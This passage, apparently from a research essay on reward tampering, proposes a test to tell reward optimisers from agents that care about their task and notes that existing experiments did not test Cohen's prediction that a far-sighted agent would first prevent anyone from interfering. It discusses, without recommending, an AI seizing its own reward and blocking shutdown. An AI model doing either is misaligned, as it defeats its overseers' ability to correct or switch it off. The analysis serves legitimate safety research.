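A more direct test would train an agent where tampering is impossible, then let it learn of an untried way to set its own reward. A reward optimiser should use this method as soon as it understands it, while an agent that cares about its task should keep working. None of these experiments did this. They also gave the agents no reason to delay tampering, because nobody was ready to switch them off for it. So they did not test Cohen's prediction that a far-sighted agent would first make sure nobody could interfere.
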